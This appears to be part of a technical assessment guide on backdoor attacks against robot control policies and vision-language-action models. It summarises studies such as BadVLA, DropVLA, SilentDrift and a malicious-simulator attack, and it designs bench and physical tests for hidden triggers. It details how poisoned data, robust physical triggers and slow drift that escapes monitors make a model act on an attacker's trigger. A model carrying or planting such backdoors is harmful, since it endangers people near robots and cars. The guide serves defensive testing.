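| Huang and colleagues, optimised object | OpenVLA | 1% | 72.2% (76.5%) | 75.3% | Chosen task completed |
| Huang and colleagues, optimised object | π0 | 1% | 91.1% (94.2%) | 78.3% | Chosen task completed |

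"OpenVLA" doesn't always mean the same model. In the bracketed scores, the unpoisoned model gets 97.5% in the BadVLA row and 76.5% in the GoBA row on the same four suites. On the Long suite, it gets 96.7% and 53.7%. BadVLA's figures are much closer to those of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that averages 97.1%, so the BadVLA experiments may have used that version or a similar one. An assessor who wants to repeat an attack as a test needs the exact version.

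### Why simple poisoning failed in one study and worked in others

*BadVLA* compares its attack with simple data poisoning, in which the researchers added the trigger to training images, gave those images random seven-number actions and mixed them with clean data. The resulting model completed no tasks, with or without the trigger, for all three triggers and all four task suites. The researchers take this as evidence that ordinary poisoning doesn't work on VLAs, but GoBA and BackdoorVLA both use ordinary poisoning successfully.

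The type of trigger doesn't explain the conflict. Li and colleagues also ran TabVLA, an attack that trains the model to open the gripper when a red dot appears in the image. A red dot is about as simple as a block of pixels, and the attack worked in 97% of runs on OpenVLA at a poisoning rate of 4%.

The random actions are a better explanation. When Guo and colleagues tested SmolVLA, average clean success was 75% and attack success 71% with random movements, compared with 91% and 90% with reversed ones. Unlike random movements, reversed ones follow a rule that the model can learn. In GoBA, the poisoned demonstrations came from people doing a real task, so they were as consistent as the clean ones.

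But a clean success rate of 75% is far above zero, so random actions alone probably don't explain the whole collapse. The share of poisoned data may explain some of it. Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of their data, whereas *BadVLA* doesn't give a rate for this comparison, and random actions on half the images could do much more damage. A fault in the training run would also fit the result, because random actions on images with a mug shouldn't make a model fail on every image without one.

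BadVLA's formula for attack success rate multiplies by clean success, so a model that can't do anything scores zero whether or not it responds to the trigger. The zeros in this comparison therefore aren't evidence that the model ignored the trigger. A fair experiment would train the same model twice with the same trigger and poisoning rate, once with random actions and once with demonstrations of a real task. Until someone does this, GoBA is the better guide to what a stranger's upload can do.

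### What to vary in a test

As in the earlier checks, a clean reference model should go through the same runs as the suspect model. For each run, it helps to record which object the gripper touches first, where it puts that object, whether the arm stops, and the size and direction of any miss. A clean model's misses should be roughly scattered. A gripper that keeps missing by the same two centimetres whenever a cup is upside down matches the FlowHijack offset, and a pass-or-fail score would not distinguish this pattern from chance failures.

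The test should use the things that will actually be near the robot, in their real sizes and packaging, because GoBA's backdoored models often ignored objects similar to the trigger. Each object needs a trial with each instruction. Twenty objects, ten instructions and three repeats make 600 runs, or about five hours at 30 seconds each, plus the time to reset the table. If a trigger works 58% of the time, as GoBA's did on OpenVLA, the attacker's task has about a 93% chance of appearing at least once in three repeats. A simulator can cover many more combinations if it has good models of the objects.

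Tests should vary the state of objects, with cups upright, on their side and upside down, and drawers and doors open in some runs and closed in others. They should also vary the background, including the people in view and what they wear. These tests need fewer repeats of each object but more imagination from the tester, because FlowHijack's trigger was a normal object in a slightly unusual state.

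An arm with six joints has too many possible starting poses to test them all. Moving each joint a little up or down from its normal position, alone and then in pairs, gives 12 + 60 = 72 poses. The attack can shift all six joints at once, so it is also useful to test a few hundred small random changes in a simulator. On the real robot, the software should save the starting pose of every run. If failures cluster around one pose, the assessor can test the clean model from that pose.

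Testers can search for triggers in VLAs with odd words and phrases, as they do for language-model planners. BackdoorVLA's trigger combines a phrase with an object, so some runs need suspect objects on the table. Fifty phrases with each of twenty objects make 1,000 pairs, which are best tested in simulation. The test should also include harmless rewordings of the task, to show how much a change of wording alone affects the clean model.

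A clear response to an odd pose or object does not prove sabotage. Guo and colleagues propose using the same technique as a watermark, so that a dataset's owner could check whether someone had trained a model on it without permission. In their tests, the true pose ranked first among the candidate poses 97.3% of the time. A supplier might therefore give an honest explanation for a strange response, but the arm would still do something nobody had asked for, so the assessor should ask for a model without that response.

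## Testing whether a trigger works outside the simulator

Many of the reported attack success rates come from simulators or recorded data. On a real robot, the trigger may be smaller or darker than it was in training, and the view of it changes as the robot moves. An assessor needs to know how often a trigger still works under these conditions, both to judge a published attack and to decide how much to trust a bench test that finds no backdoor.

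### Three kinds of transfer

Researchers say that an attack works "in the physical world" after three quite different experiments.

| Transfer | What the model learns from | What the tester does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated to real | A simulated scene with a simulated trigger | Runs the policy on a robot and puts up a real object |
| Edited to real | Real images with the trigger pasted or painted in | Puts a real object in front of the camera |
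| Real to real | Recordings that contain the real object | Uses the same object again |

The simulated-to-real experiment is the hardest for the attacker because the scene, sensors and motors all change along with the trigger. The policy may fail on the robot even without the trigger. In the edited-to-real experiment, mainly the trigger changes. The cone attack on lane detectors was an edited-to-real experiment, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) cites it as confirmation that real objects can activate a backdoor planted with edited images.

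Real-to-real success rates are often high, but they may be a poor guide to how well a trigger works in a different room or with a different camera. Success also depends on the choice of object. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing seven different triggers and found that all except earrings worked well if the attacker controlled 15% to 25% of the training data. Earrings were much less effective, and moving them off the face reduced their success.

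Factory robots may be the best case for an attacker, because a camera above a workbench has nearly the same view every time. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) poisoned five demonstrations (10%) for each of two tasks on two commercial arms. When a common workshop object lay near the edge of the camera's view, the arm dropped a screw or some solder wire while lifting it. The attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 runs for every combination of task and arm, though even 10 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate of about 69%. The study doesn't make clear whether the trigger object was on the table during recording or added to the images later, so this might be an edited-to-real result.

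Attack success rates have been lower in tests of VLAs on real arms. Huang and colleagues tested 1% poisoning with an extra blue cup on the table as the trigger. With the cup present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs and failed the user's task in 72. It also failed the user's task in 32 of 80 runs without the cup, so the cup explains the failure in only about half the runs.

### Daze and the malicious simulator

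*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, a backdoor attack on reinforcement learning that neither reads nor changes the rewards. Developers often calculate rewards in their own code, outside the simulator, so the simulator's supplier never receives them. This seemed to protect developers because earlier attacks had to read or change the rewards.

The malicious simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the observation it returns. The policy chooses an action, and one of two things happens:

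- If the action is close to the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't move the robot at all. It returns the same scene without the trigger, and training continues normally.
- If the action is different, the simulator ignores the policy's commands for a few steps and moves the robot at random. The further the action was from the target, the longer this lasts.

Random movement usually earns less reward because the robot goes off course or crashes. The developer's own reward code assigns this lower reward, so ordinary training teaches the policy to choose the target action whenever the trigger appears. The policy never learns that this action is dangerous at that moment, because the simulator doesn't carry it out.

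The proof that this works relies on random behaviour being a bad strategy. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy π reasonable if it does better than a random action in every state *s*:

$$V_\pi(s)\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\,\mathcal{U}(A)}\big[\,Q_\pi(s,a')\,\big]$$

*V* is the policy's expected total reward from state *s*, and *Q* is the expected total if it first takes action *a*′. The right-hand side averages *Q* over all possible actions with equal weight. The assumption is that for every policy that isn't reasonable, there is a reasonable one that earns more from every state. Under this assumption, two theorems show that the best possible policy in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and that it is also the best possible policy for the original task. Better training therefore doesn't remove the backdoor and may even make it more reliable.

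Taken literally, the assumption excludes many tasks, though Rathbun and colleagues call it "fairly weak". Suppose a policy behaves randomly only at the start of a corridor and perfectly afterwards. Once the robot is past the start and can't return, no other policy gets more reward, so the assumption fails. This probably matters little in practice, since they argue that the attack still works if the robot has any chance of reaching a state where random movement lowers its reward, and their experiments support that. But the theorems apply to perfect policies in a simulator, so they guarantee nothing about a physical robot.

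### The TurtleBot test

For the main hardware test, Rathbun and colleagues used two small wheeled research robots called TurtleBot2s. One robot had to wait at an intersection until the other, coming from the side, had crossed or turned off. The waiting robot's policy received the last eight images from a depth camera, each 84 by 84 pixels, and set the speed of the left and right wheels. The trigger was a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera, meant to make the robot accelerate. In simulation, they slightly varied the trigger's position, size and depth values. For the real test, they cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

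The table gives results in simulation, averaged over five training runs per attack. Wheel commands range from −1 to 1, and attack success is the share of triggered observations for which both commands were within 0.2 of the target. TrojDRL and SleeperNets are earlier attacks that Rathbun and colleagues adapted to this task, and both need access to the rewards.

| Policy | Attack success | Average total reward without the trigger |
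|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 238.4 |
| Daze | 92.3% | 226.7 |
| TrojDRL | 65.5% | 223.8 |
| SleeperNets | 99.8% | 158.6 |

The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps and the random spells took up another 2.3%, so the attacker altered about 3.3% of the steps. In a second task, a Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The attack succeeded 93.2% of the time in simulation. Average reward fell from 441 to 393.

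The evidence from the real robots is much thinner. It consists of videos, and plots of the robot's speed in two runs per task, one with the foam shape and one without. In the intersection videos, the robot waits correctly when the shape is absent. When the shape is present, it begins to stop, then drives on and hits the other robot. The Fetch robot turns sharply left, crashes and drops the ball. There is no success rate for the physical robots, so the 92.3% figure is not a hardware result.

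Rathbun and colleagues also made the physical test easier than the attack they describe, in which the attacker publishes a general simulator without knowing the customer's task or building. For the experiment, they built simulated and real scenes of nearly identical size and surrounded both with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. They don't report how a clean policy reacts to the foam shape. A clean robot might well behave oddly with an unfamiliar object in front of its camera, although accelerating towards another robot would be an unusual reaction.

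This is the first backdoor in reinforcement learning to be triggered on robotic hardware, as the paper states, though one passage omits the restriction to reinforcement learning. Outside reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues had already driven a small vehicle off course in 2022, and TrojanRobot had worked on real robot arms in 2024.

A developer could look for a simulator like this by logging each command and the movement that followed, then searching for periods where the two don't match. Rathbun and colleagues warn that an attacker could disguise these mismatches as the random disturbances that simulators often add on purpose. They recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, though they admit that inspection can miss things.

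### When the robot has more than one sensor

Visual triggers are harder to use against a robot whose policy takes both camera and LiDAR input. The attacker can put a printed patch on the floor, but the LiDAR readings still vary with the robot's position and surroundings. If training paired the patch with only some LiDAR readings, the patch may not activate the backdoor when the readings are different.

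Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, address this problem by training the policy to react to many slightly different patches made by an image generator. The attacker then prints one of them. During training, the researchers also vary the patch's size, brightness and contrast, cover part of it at random, and insert it only in the steps that affect learning most.

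The policies were trained in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and tested on a TurtleBot3 that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot's policy received a camera image and 36 LiDAR distances. The paper's abstract also mentions odometry, the robot's estimate of its own movement, but the tested policy didn't use it. PPO and TRPO are common reinforcement-learning methods. The attack figures are the share of runs on the real robot in which it did what the attacker chose, such as turning right or stopping, after the patch came into view.

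| Policy | PPO, goal reached without patch | PPO, attack success | TRPO, goal reached without patch | TRPO, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Family of patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

All the attacks used a 5% poisoning rate and the same random changes to the patch's appearance. The new attack's success on PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 56.7% without the random changes. These drops are the clearest measurements of how much an attacker gains by preparing for the real world.

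The explanation is less certain than the gain. Huang and colleagues argue that training on many patches makes the attack vary less as the LiDAR readings change. If *L*(*p*, *s*) is the distance between the robot's action and the attacker's for patch *p* and readings *s*, averaging over patches does give

$$\mathrm{Var}_{s}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\,L(p,s)\,\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\,\mathrm{Var}_{s}\,L(p,s)\,\big]$$

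so the average over the family varies no more than a typical single patch does. But a well-chosen single patch could do better than a typical one, and the robot on the floor meets only one patch at a time. Nor did they run an experiment with the LiDAR removed. Changes in light or camera angle might explain much of the fixed patch's failure.

The paper doesn't report how many runs the percentages come from, or how a clean policy reacts to the patch. It describes an attacker who can only add visual triggers to a small share of the training data, but its method adjusts the policy's weights directly towards the attacker's action, so the attacker would have to run the training.

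### Distance and angle

*Detector Collapse*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), has the most detailed measurements of how distance and angle affect a trigger. The paper describes backdoors that make an object detector miss nearly everything or report many false objects. They trained one version on images with fixed patterns and tested it with printed copies. For another version, they used an image generator to paint varied basketballs into the training images, then tested it with a real ball. They filmed 100 consecutive frames in each of five distance zones between 1 and 5 metres and each of five angle zones between 15° and 165°. The table gives the share of frames in which the trigger worked.

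| Trigger | Distance, zones 1 to 5 | Angle, zones 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed chessboard | 54%, 83%, 32%, 5%, 0% | 17%, 67%, 93%, 66%, 15% |
| Printed basketball | 54%, 90%, 40%, 5%, 0% | 15%, 55%, 95%, 60%, 14% |
| Real basketball | 54%, 96%, 98%, 87%, 41% | 58%, 85%, 92%, 86%, 60% |

The printed triggers worked well only from the front and at one distance. The real ball was far more reliable, though it failed in about half the frames at the ends of the range. A tester who placed a printed pattern only in the farthest zone would have seen no response. Frames from the same zone resemble each other, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

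Some triggers depend less on appearance. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor activated by how objects are positioned relative to each other. The backdoor worked almost every time in four videos with varied light, angle and distance, and about 5% less often in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances.

### Light, motion blur and frame rate

Lighting can disable a trigger completely, as sunlight apparently did with the cones in the lane-detection tests. The TurtleBot3 study includes brightness among its random changes but doesn't report results for different lighting.

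None of these studies measured motion blur. (Blurring the image in software, as in the TrojanRobot tests, isn't the same as moving the camera.) A rough calculation shows why slow robots can't settle the question. An object that passes sideways smears across about

$$b \approx \frac{f\,v\,t}{d}$$

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *v* the speed, *t* the exposure time and *d* the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a patch one metre from a TurtleBot3 at its top speed of 0.22 metres per second smears by about 2 pixels. A sign five metres to the side of a car at 50 km/h smears by about 28.

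The studies didn't vary the frame rate either. The TurtleBot3's camera took 22 to 24 images per second, so the robot would take over 400 images while crossing the 1-to-5-metre range of the basketball test. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera taking 10 images per second would take about three over the same distance. A trigger that works in half of all frames would be much less dependable on the car, particularly if the software needs several consecutive detections before it acts.

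### Domain randomisation and fine-tuning on real data

Developers use two main methods to help a policy trained in simulation work on a real robot, and it would help if either also removed backdoors. The first is domain randomisation, which *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes as drawing the simulator's uncertain parameters from a range around their usual values, so that the policy doesn't depend on any exact value. The second is fine-tuning the policy on data from the real robot.

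No study here measured whether a developer's own domain randomisation weakens a backdoor. Some evidence suggests that randomisation can help the attacker, since varying the patch's appearance raised the attack's success on the TurtleBot3 from 56.7% to 83.5%. Xu and colleagues, who gave simulated objects false physical shapes, argue but didn't test that randomisation wouldn't remove their poison, because it usually changes mass, friction and scale but not shape.

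Evidence on whether fine-tuning removes backdoors is mostly discouraging. In *Detector Collapse*, the detector's accuracy with the trigger present was below 13 after fine-tuning on 10% of the clean test images, compared with about 33 for a clean detector. On an industrial arm, the dropping behaviour still occurred in 4, 4 and 3 of 5 runs after fine-tuning with clean data at 2%, 4% and 8%, though five runs are too few to tell these results apart. Zhou and colleagues showed that a VLA backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning did so on a real arm. Neither Daze nor the patch attack has been tested this way, so whether fine-tuning on real data removes a backdoor that came from a simulator has not been measured.

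### Fragile triggers or prepared attackers

There is a good case that physical noise protects robots. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed that triggers with a fixed place and appearance become far less effective when either changes. The results for the printed patterns and the three earlier attacks on the TurtleBot3 fit that finding. Unlike researchers, attackers may also be unable to rehearse on the victim's robot, and each failed attempt risks discovery. The Daze team, for example, built their simulator to match the room.

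Most of these failures have known remedies that an attacker could use. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes scaling the trigger with the object it is on, to allow for distance, and training against the physical disturbances most likely to hide the trigger. The real basketball and the family of patches show similar gains. An attacker also may not need a reliable trigger. If a patch on a warehouse floor works one time in five, a robot that drives past it ten times has about an 89% chance of reacting at least once, provided the passes are independent.

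The measurements support the second view when the attacker controls training or can shape the poisoned data. Physical noise protects better against a hurried attacker who uses a fixed pattern, but an assessor usually can't know which kind of attacker they face. A trigger that fails in a bench test therefore shouldn't count as harmless until it has also failed at other distances, angles and speeds.

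### Designing a physical test

This test is for a single suspect object found by an earlier search. It compares the suspect policy with a clean reference policy in three scenes: one with the suspect object, one with a control object and one with neither. If the suspect policy was trained in a simulator, the reference should be trained in a different one, because a policy trained in the same simulator may have the same backdoor.

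The control object should resemble the suspect object in everything except the feature that might be the trigger. For the foam plus sign, a foam disc of the same area could hang in the same place. For a printed patch, the assessor can print the same colours in a scrambled pattern. For the basketball, a plain orange ball would do. The control lets the assessor distinguish a response to the suspect object from a response to anything in that position.

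| Which runs go wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Suspect policy, with the suspect object only | A backdoor with a fairly exact trigger |
| Suspect policy, with both objects | A backdoor with a broad trigger, or a weakness from its training |
| Both policies, with the suspect object only | The object itself disturbs the sensors or blocks the way |
| Both policies, in every scene | Poor transfer to the real robot, or a fault in the test |

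The assessor should vary the object's distance, height and angle, the light, and the robot's starting position and speed. Testing every combination would take too long, so the assessor should draw one at random for each trial and use the same list for all six pairs of policy and scene. Xu and colleagues' physical trials are a good model. For each of three objects, they tested a clean and a poisoned policy from the same 20 positions, three times each, for 360 trials. The clean policies succeeded in 93.3% of positions and the poisoned ones in 31.7%. The three repeats agreed in 116 of 120 cases, so testing 60 different positions once each would have been more informative than testing 20 positions three times.

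The number of trials needed depends on how often the robot fails without the suspect object. If it fails 10% of the time, the assessor needs about 32 trials in each scene to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the object raises the failure rate to 40%. Showing a rise to 25% takes about 100 trials, and a rise to 20% about 200. With 32 trials for each of the six pairs, the test has 192 runs, which take a little over six hours at two minutes each.

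If the suspect behaviour never appears in 32 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 9% in the conditions tested. For safety, the first runs should be slow, with soft obstacles and someone at the emergency stop. Some later runs need to be at working speed, because at low speed the camera images are less blurred and the robot gets more images of the object.

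## Measuring what one triggered action does as the machine moves on

After finding a trigger, an assessor needs to find out whether the machine can undo the wrong action in the time and space it has. A car that wrongly accelerates for a tenth of a second can ease off, but a robot that lets go of a glass cannot undo the release.

### A wrong acceleration between two cars

Suppose two cars drive at the same speed, 20 metres apart. A trigger makes the rear car accelerate at *a* = 3 m/s² while the front car keeps its speed. After a time *t*, the rear car is closing at a speed of *at* and has used up ½*at*² of the gap *g*. With this smaller gap, the ring-road formula for the least braking that avoids a collision becomes

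$$b=\frac{(at)^2}{2\,\big(g-\tfrac{1}{2}at^2\big)}$$

The time to collision is the remaining gap divided by the closing speed.

| Acceleration lasts | Closing speed | Gap left | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.3 m/s | 20.0 m | 67 s | Almost none |
| 1 s | 3 m/s | 18.5 m | 6.2 s | 0.2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 6 m/s | 14.0 m | 2.3 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 9 m/s | 6.5 m | 0.7 s | 6.2 m/s² |
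| 3.5 s | 10.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.15 s | 34 m/s² |

One wrong step of 0.1 seconds is easy to correct, but after three seconds the car needs an emergency stop. If the tyres allow braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car has about 0.16 seconds to start braking fully, and it travels another 0.9 metres for every 0.1 seconds of delay. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the collision is already unavoidable.

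The danger grows slowly at first, then very quickly, so a test that ends one second after the trigger appears would make this backdoor look harmless. The starting gap matters just as much. In the ring-road insurance attack, the gap was about two metres and the crash came after one second.

### Letting go of an object

An object released at height *h* reaches the surface below after

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{9.81}}$$

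seconds, with *h* in metres. From half a metre, that is 0.32 seconds, or about three control steps for a robot that takes ten steps per second. After the first step, the object has already fallen 5 cm and is probably out of the gripper's reach. If the policy outputs chunks of eight steps, it may not take a new image for 0.8 seconds, by which time the object has been on the floor for nearly half a second. One gripper command is therefore enough to cause the damage. (A slow gripper might only loosen its hold in one step, so the assessor should measure this on the real hardware.)

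The same command can be harmless in another state. If the arm drops a wooden block from 2 cm above the table, it can pick the block up again. An action is reversible if the machine can bring itself and its surroundings back to an acceptable state before anyone or anything comes to harm, and this has to be judged for each situation:

| Command | Usually reversible | Usually irreversible |
|---|---|---|
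| Open the gripper | The object rests on the table | The arm holds a glass above the floor |
| Accelerate | The road ahead is clear | A car is a few metres ahead |
| Steer left | The next lane is empty | A lorry is coming the other way |
| Stop | The robot is in an empty aisle | The car is on a level crossing |
| Tilt the hand | The cup is empty | The cup holds hot water |

An arm can often undo its own movement but not the movement of the objects it touched. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a method that makes an arm retrace its path when a monitor predicts failure. The software records the arm's actual movements, because a blocked arm may not have carried out its commands. The arm still returns only approximately to its earlier position. Objects it moved may stay displaced, and the arm may push them further on its way back.

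### DropVLA and the gripper command

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor around the single command to open the gripper. An earlier version of the paper called the attack TabVLA. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO's Spatial suite after poisoning a few of its 432 demonstrations.

In each test, the trigger was a red circle pasted into the camera image, a word added to the instruction, or both. It appeared just after the arm had lifted an object off the table. An attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The results table gives the average success rate over three training runs.

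| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 1.25% poisoned | 0.31% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Word | 100% | 66.7% | 31.2% |
| Both | 100% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The lowest poisoning rate amounts to one or two poisoned demonstrations. Without the trigger, the models with the red-circle backdoor kept 98.5% to 99.2% of a clean model's success, so ordinary testing would not expose them.

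The averages for the word are misleading. At 0.31%, the reported spread matches one training run at about 92% and two near zero. At 1.25%, it matches two runs near 100% and one near zero. The model seems to learn the word almost completely or not at all, depending on chance in training, so a supplier who retrains a model on the same poisoned data may deliver a backdoor that was absent from the version the buyer tested.

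The gripper opened 7 to 9 milliseconds after the trigger appeared, but a real robot would probably take longer, because this delay is in simulator time and excludes the model's computation. The paper gives a control rate of 500 steps per second but limits each run to 220 steps. At that rate a run would last 0.44 seconds, too short to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate, so 500 is probably the simulator's internal rate rather than the policy's. On a real arm, the delay depends mainly on when the policy next receives an image.

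Changing the circle's size, shape or transparency made almost no difference. Moving it from the top-left corner to the centre of the image reduced success to 0.5% for the model trained on the circle alone and to 31% for the one trained on both triggers.

The circle also worked in LIBERO's Goal suite, which the fine-tuning data did not cover. The gripper opened in 96.3% of runs with the circle, whereas the word alone worked in one run out of 138. These rates count only runs in which the robot reached the state where the trigger could appear, 134 of 200 for the circle. Excluding the other runs is reasonable because a robot can't drop an object it hasn't picked up, but 96.3% is therefore not the share of all runs that end in a drop.

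On a real Franka arm with π0-fast and a blue cube as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials at a poisoning rate of 4%. BackdoorVLA had reached 50% with the same kind of arm, model and cube. Xu and colleagues link the lower rate to the camera's movement, which shifts the cube's position in the image. They don't report how often the arm drops objects by accident when the cube is absent, so some of the 20% may be accidental drops.

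A test for this kind of backdoor has to show the suspect object while the arm is holding something, because a gripper that is already open has nothing to drop. The paper also suggests slightly changing the image around critical moments and measuring how often the gripper opens.

### SilentDrift and errors that add up

A backdoor can also do harm through many small errors. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, a paper in the Findings of ACL 2026, exploit the fact that the robot takes no new image during an action chunk. Because each movement is relative to the last position, a backdoor that adds an offset δ to each of the *K* movements in a chunk produces a total error of

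$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

Ten movements, each 2 mm too far to the left, leave the gripper 2 cm off, enough to miss the handle of a cup. In the paper's example, an offset of 1 mm per movement adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 movements. If the model output absolute positions instead, a 1 mm offset would stay at 1 mm.

The offsets grow smoothly, so a monitor that looks for sudden changes in speed has little to detect. Averaging overlapping predictions, which some robots do to smooth their movements, doesn't help much either, because it cancels errors in random directions but not a slow drift in a consistent direction.

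In the LIBERO tests, the trigger was a small red circle that appeared only as the gripper approached the object. The attacker had poisoned one demonstration per task, about 2% of the data. The figures are averages over the four suites.

| Model | Clean model's success | Backdoored model, no trigger | Attack success rate | Success with trigger (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% | About 6% |
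| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% | About 7% |

The attack success rate is the fraction of the backdoored model's normal task success that is lost when the trigger is present, so a gripper that closes on empty air and one that knocks a cup over count as the same failure.

Xu and colleagues describe the drift as impossible to notice by eye, and support this with one pair of image sequences and a plot of the arm's path. The paper gives the drift as 0.3 metres, although the trigger appears only when the gripper is within 15 cm of the object. If the arm ended up 30 cm away, anyone watching would notice. The paper doesn't explain how these figures fit together, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a person would miss such a drift.

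The attack rarely worked when the trigger appeared only 5 cm from the object, because too few movements were left for the error to build up.

### Whether the policy recovers

The longer the trigger stays in view, the longer the wrong behaviour lasts. Suppose the rear car in the driving example is travelling at 50 km/h and the trigger is a roadside object visible from 30 metres away. The car passes the object after about 1.8 seconds, and then needs to brake at only about 1 m/s² to avoid hitting the car ahead. If the trigger is on the back of the car ahead, it stays in view and grows larger as the gap closes, so the acceleration can continue until the crash. The trigger on the car is therefore far more dangerous, even with the same attack success rate. A policy with a memory may also keep reacting after the trigger has gone, as in the attack that used another car's lane change.

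How often a policy takes a new image affects both its chance of seeing a brief trigger and how long its response can last. A policy that takes a new image only after each one-second chunk of actions has roughly an even chance of missing a trigger that is visible for half a second. If it does respond, the wrong movements can continue for the whole chunk, even after the trigger is gone.

SilentDrift's attack success rate was 56.1% when the model took a new image after every movement. The rate rose as the model made more movements between images, with most of the rise between one movement and four. SilentDrift attributes the lower rate to the model correcting the drift when it gets a new image. Correction can't be the full explanation if the trigger still cuts the robot's success by more than half. The trigger is probably still visible in the new image, so the model adds the offset again. Frequent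 replanning helps most once the trigger is out of the camera's view.

What happens after a triggered action depends on whether the training data covered the new state, such as a cup lying on its side or a gripper 5 cm too far left. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well robot policies without backdoors continue from such states. They collected simulated runs that had gone wrong, restored the robot and the objects to their state at the moment of the error, and let each policy try to finish the original task.

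On LIBERO, all six policies completed at least 85% of tasks from the normal start, but even π0.5, the best at recovery, recovered in only 64.4% of the test cases. UnifoLM, the best from the normal start at 98.8%, recovered in 48.0%. A high clean success rate is therefore a poor guide to recovery. The exact recovery rates depend on how the researchers chose the cases, because they removed those that nearly every policy or almost no policy could solve, and those with irreversible damage.

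Policies were especially poor at recovering from their own mistakes. In RoboTwin, the other simulator in the study, a policy recovered from 15–20% of its own errors, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58–70% of the same errors. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since every case began with a failure by the original policy. The gap is still a reason to doubt that a backdoored policy will repair the damage it has done.

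Starting from 30 steps before the error raised π0.5's recovery rate from 64.4% to 74.0%, but the simulator put the objects back as well as the arm. Backing up a real robot would not undo a spilled drink, so the gain would probably be smaller. If the trigger is still in view, the robot may also repeat the same mistake.

### Attack success on recordings and harm in closed loop

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, both on recordings and in closed loop. The attack garbles the spelling and capitalization of the model's text input, so it isn't a backdoor, but the measurements apply to backdoors too.

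The table shows two of the open-loop attacks, one that changed the model's written account of how the car relates to other road users and one that made the planned path worse. The collision rate covers only the successful attacks, and the last column compares it with the same model's rate on normal text.

| Model and what changed | Attack success | Collision rate | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
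| Alpamayo 1, reasoning | 88.9% | 7.3% | 0.8 points lower |
| Alpamayo 1, path | 33.6% | 15.6% | 5.8 points higher |
| Alpamayo 1.5, reasoning | 62.6% | 4.9% | No change |
| Alpamayo 1.5, path | 11.5% | 10.7% | 10.7 points higher |

The attacks with higher success rates did less harm, so ranking them by success rate alone would put the less harmful ones first.

In closed loop, the path attack succeeded in 72% of 50 simulated drives for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. These rates are not directly comparable with the open-loop ones, though they look worse, because the two tests count different things. In open loop, the attacker could try up to 100 garbled versions of the text and needed only one to work. In closed loop, the attack used one random version at each step, and it succeeded if the car strayed further from its reference path for a sustained period than it did with normal text.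 Such deviations often have no serious consequence. For Alpamayo 1, about 36 successful attacks produced only three or four additional collisions.

When success means a collision, the closed-loop rate is usually lower because the planner can brake or steer away. For this reason, *KG-ASG* (2026), a study of generated traffic scenarios, compares each controller with its own closed-loop baseline rather than comparing the two rates directly.

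Even without an attack, Alpamayo 1.5 left the road so often that the garbled text sometimes reduced the number of off-road incidents. That number was therefore a poor measure of the attack's effect on this model in these scenes.

Counting collisions can also understate danger. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that sends false data to cars that share their sensor readings. In the CARLA simulator, the attack delayed the victim's braking for a stopped vehicle in 4 of 10 runs, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst run, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was about 60 cm, or 0.1 seconds, from a collision. A collision count would miss this run if the recording stopped there.

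### What to report

For each trigger, an assessor should report at least these four measures, along with the same measures for the suspect model without the trigger and for a clean model with it.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of runs with contact, and the speed at impact |
| Minimum time to collision | The smallest value of gap divided by closing speed during the run |
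| Contact force | The highest force between the robot and a person or object |
| Distance travelled before recovery | How far the machine moves from the first wrong action until it is back on course and stays there |

The bump between two small robots in the TurtleBot test and a car crash at 9 m/s each count as one collision, but the speed at impact distinguishes them.

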